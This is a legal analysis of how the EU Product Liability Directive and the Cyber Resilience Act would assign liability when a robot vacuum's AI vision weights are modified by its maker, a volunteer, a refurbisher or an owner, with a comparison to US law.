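### One vacuum, four situations

Suppose that in January 2028, after both laws have taken full effect, a maker sells a robot vacuum that relies on its camera to avoid stairs. Two years later, somebody changes its obstacle-recognition model to detect glass doors better. The new weights are worse at detecting stairs, and the vacuum falls onto a visitor and breaks her wrist.

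| Situation | Liability under the directive | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The maker sent out the change, learned of the defect and left it unpatched | The maker is liable | The maker must handle vulnerabilities, but this defect isn't one |
| A volunteer published the change for free | The volunteer is exempt | The volunteer has none |
| A company sold refurbished vacuums with the change | The company is liable if the change is a "substantial modification" | The company has a maker's duties if the change is substantial under the Act's own test |
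| The owner installed the change alone, at home | The owner is not liable | The owner has none |

The maker's position is the clearest. It supplied the software that made the vacuum defective, so it cannot argue that the defect appeared after the sale. It also knew about the defect, so it cannot use the defence, sometimes open to makers, that nobody could have discovered it at the time. A warning in the manual to keep the vacuum away from stairs would not be enough to make the vacuum safe.

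The visitor might find it hard to prove that the model caused the fall. The court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume that the vacuum was defective if the maker refuses. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect was likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

The volunteer has good protection. Even if a court decided that weights were not open-source software and so fell outside the exemption, the volunteer would not have placed a product on the market, because that requires a commercial activity. A bounty like the Fulu Foundation's is a harder case, because the directive lacks the Act's rule that the way developers financed their work does not determine whether it is commercial. The visitor could still sue the volunteer for negligence under national law,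 which the directive leaves in place.

She might prefer to sue the maker, which has more money. The maker would argue that its own model detected stairs properly and that it never approved the volunteer's model. She could reply that the maker could send updates and so kept control of the vacuum. That argument seems weak if the owner had deliberately replaced the maker's software, but no court has ruled on it. If the original model was also unsafe near stairs and this contributed to the fall, the volunteer's part in the accident would not reduce what the maker owed her.

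### When a repair makes the repairer a manufacturer

The directive treats a business as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product without the maker's approval and then sells it, so the refurbishing company's liability depends on which changes count as substantial. The product safety rules for the device determine this first. If they set no threshold, a change is substantial when it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or creates a different hazard.

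The new weights made a fall more likely, which meets the article's condition about risk. It is less clear that they changed the vacuum's performance, since it still cleans floors and avoids most obstacles. The relevant recital is looser than the article because it treats a change in the risk profile alone as enough. A court should follow the article, but a lawyer for the visitor would quote the recital.

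Under this test, a company that sells a patch for the vacuum may well become the manufacturer if the patch makes the vacuum more dangerous, but probably doesn't if the patch makes it safer, because the risk has not increased. The company might not know which kind of patch it has sold until somebody gets hurt, so it would have to test the vacuum on stairs as well as on glass.

If the change is substantial, the visitor can claim from the company, and a new ten-year period for claims begins. The company is not liable for damage caused by a part that the change did not affect, such as a battery that catches fire. If the change is not substantial, the company is probably only a distributor. Unless it had put its own brand on the vacuum, it would then be liable only if it failed to name the maker or its own supplier within a month of being asked.

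If the refurbisher had bought the weights from a small software firm instead of using a volunteer's, the visitor could have claimed compensation from both businesses. The directive allows the two businesses to agree in advance that the refurbisher won't recover the cost of a claim from the small firm, which might make it easier for a few specialists to sell repairs.

The Cyber Resilience Act instead treats a change as substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters its intended purpose. Better glass recognition seems to do neither. But weights from a stranger could contain a hidden trigger, and an authority might conclude that installing them without checks had increased the cybersecurity risk. The company would then need to assess the vacuum's conformity and provide support for the device. Orrick explains that the Commission's final guidance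 limits the company's duties to the modified parts if the security of the product as a whole is unaffected. Even so, a small firm could find these duties difficult to meet. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, when the Commission published the guidance in July, there was still no official standard that a firm could follow to be presumed compliant.

A security patch that only closes a vulnerability is not a substantial modification under the Act. A repair shop that sells old vacuums with a newer libcurl therefore faces much less legal risk than one that retrains the vacuums' AI models.

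### The owner at home, and the owner with a business

The directive counts people who make a product for their own use as manufacturers, but they are liable only if they supply the product, or first put it into use, in the course of a commercial activity. A householder who installs new weights does neither.

The visitor could still sue the owner for negligence under national law. Her case would be stronger if the volunteers had warned that nobody had tested the weights on stairs. If the vacuum had injured the owner instead, a claim against the maker would probably fail, or the court could reduce the compensation because of the owner's own fault.

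A hotel that installs the weights on its two hundred vacuums has a less certain legal position. It doesn't sell vacuums, but it uses them commercially. The directive treats a substantially modified product as new, and a software modification as taking effect when someone installs it. A court could therefore find that the hotel had put two hundred new products into service and was their manufacturer. The hotel would reply that "putting into service" covers only products not previously placed on the market, and that the maker had sold these in 2028.

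### Do the rules discourage makers from opening devices?

Makers have some reason to worry about letting owners install their own software. Even if an owner signs away the right to compensation in return for an unlock code, that term has no effect against an injured person. The maker also has to prove that a defect probably appeared after the sale, which is harder if owners can install anything. Investigators face a similar difficulty with the openpilot crashes. A device could reduce the problem by keeping a reliable record of the software it ran.

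However, the directive does not make a maker responsible for everything that owners install on an unlocked device. Under recital 18, a maker does not consent to someone else's component merely by making its installation technically possible or failing to forbid it. But if the maker signs a volunteer's patch and sends it to every customer, it has authorised the patch and is liable for it. Customers would reasonably expect this, yet the liability gives a cautious maker a reason to leave a good repair on the volunteers' website, where few owners will find it.

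The same rule could complicate the handover suggested in the Act's recital 61. A maker that gives its source code and signing key to a successor that will keep patching the vacuum has presumably consented to the successor's updates and could be liable for them. Publishing the code and unlocking the vacuums would involve less consent. A maker that wants to limit its liability might therefore prefer to leave owners without an organised successor, which is worse for those who can't install firmware themselves.

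Keeping a model's weights secret protects a maker less than before, because the maker may have to disclose them to the court. If the weights are published, the visitor's expert could run the model on photographs of the staircase and show that it missed the edge.

Annex I of the Act requires makers to protect programs only against changes "not authorised by the user". An owner who deliberately installs new firmware has authorised the change, so a maker could meet the requirement with a lock that the owner can open. Makers may still claim that the Act forces them to lock owners out, and a lock that only the maker can open may be cheaper to design.

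The support duty makes some outside help more attractive to makers. A maker that fixes a flaw in Linux or libcurl and keeps the patch to itself has to add it again whenever it adopts a new version. If the project accepts the fix, the next version already includes it, which could save a good deal of work over a support period of five years or more. Makers can contribute fixes and still keep their own application, weights and signing key private. The Act therefore gives them a fairly strong reason to work with open-source projects, and a much weaker one to let owners change their devices.

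The case for opening a device is strongest after support ends, when the maker may still be liable but no longer wants to pay for patches. Once an owner has replaced the firmware and the maker can no longer update the device, the maker has a better argument that it has lost control of it. Courts would have to decide whether merely allowing owners to replace the firmware is enough to show loss of control.

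### What makers and open-source groups want

Industry groups have mostly asked for clearer and lighter rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (July 2024) urged the Commission to make certain parts of the Act workable for makers, users and authorities. Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) describes what the industry gained from the final guidance. The Coalition had feared that a security update to an older product could force a maker to bring the whole product into compliance, or that every small bug fix would restart the five-year support period. The Commission clarified that neither is the case. It also let makers share fixes with open-source projects through existing channels.

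The Coalition's statement doesn't discuss whether owners should be able to install their own software, so it doesn't show how makers would respond to that proposal. The concerns raised in it do suggest that makers worry routine repairs will create paperwork, and the final guidance has eased some of that worry.

Open-source groups worried about becoming responsible for software they give away. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* quotes Mike Milinkovich, director of the Eclipse Foundation, which supports many open-source projects: "In general, we are pleased with the outcome". He particularly welcomed the recognition of stewards. But a working group that his foundation started, whose members include Microsoft, Siemens and Bosch, has since published a paper on open questions about that role, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience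 Act*. The Cybersecurity Coalition shares one of the concerns. The final guidance does not make clear that a company giving only incidental help to a project is not its steward, so such a company might decide it is safer not to help at all.

Many people in open source may not know whether the Act applies to them. *The CRA Readiness Reality* (Liu, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of respondents had little or no familiarity with it. A volunteer who wrongly believes that the Act applies to unpaid work could stop publishing repairs that the exemptions cover.

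### The United States

American law has no single equivalent of either European law. State courts decide most injury claims under tort law, the general law on compensation for harm. Many states hold sellers of defective products liable without proof of carelessness, but the law is unsettled on when software alone counts as a product. Heather Meeker identified this uncertainty in the early openpilot release. A maker can often defend itself by showing that someone substantially altered the product after the sale. In some states this defense fails if the maker could have foreseen the alteration, which might be easier to argue when the device is unlocked.

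Federal law also sets no general minimum for security updates to consumer devices. Some state laws that give owners access to parts, tools or manuals, such as New York's, also protect the maker from liability for damage an owner or independent shop does to a device during a repair. An American owner may thus have a legal right, not provided by the two European laws, to a maker's repair tools, but less assurance that the maker will patch the device in its fourth year.
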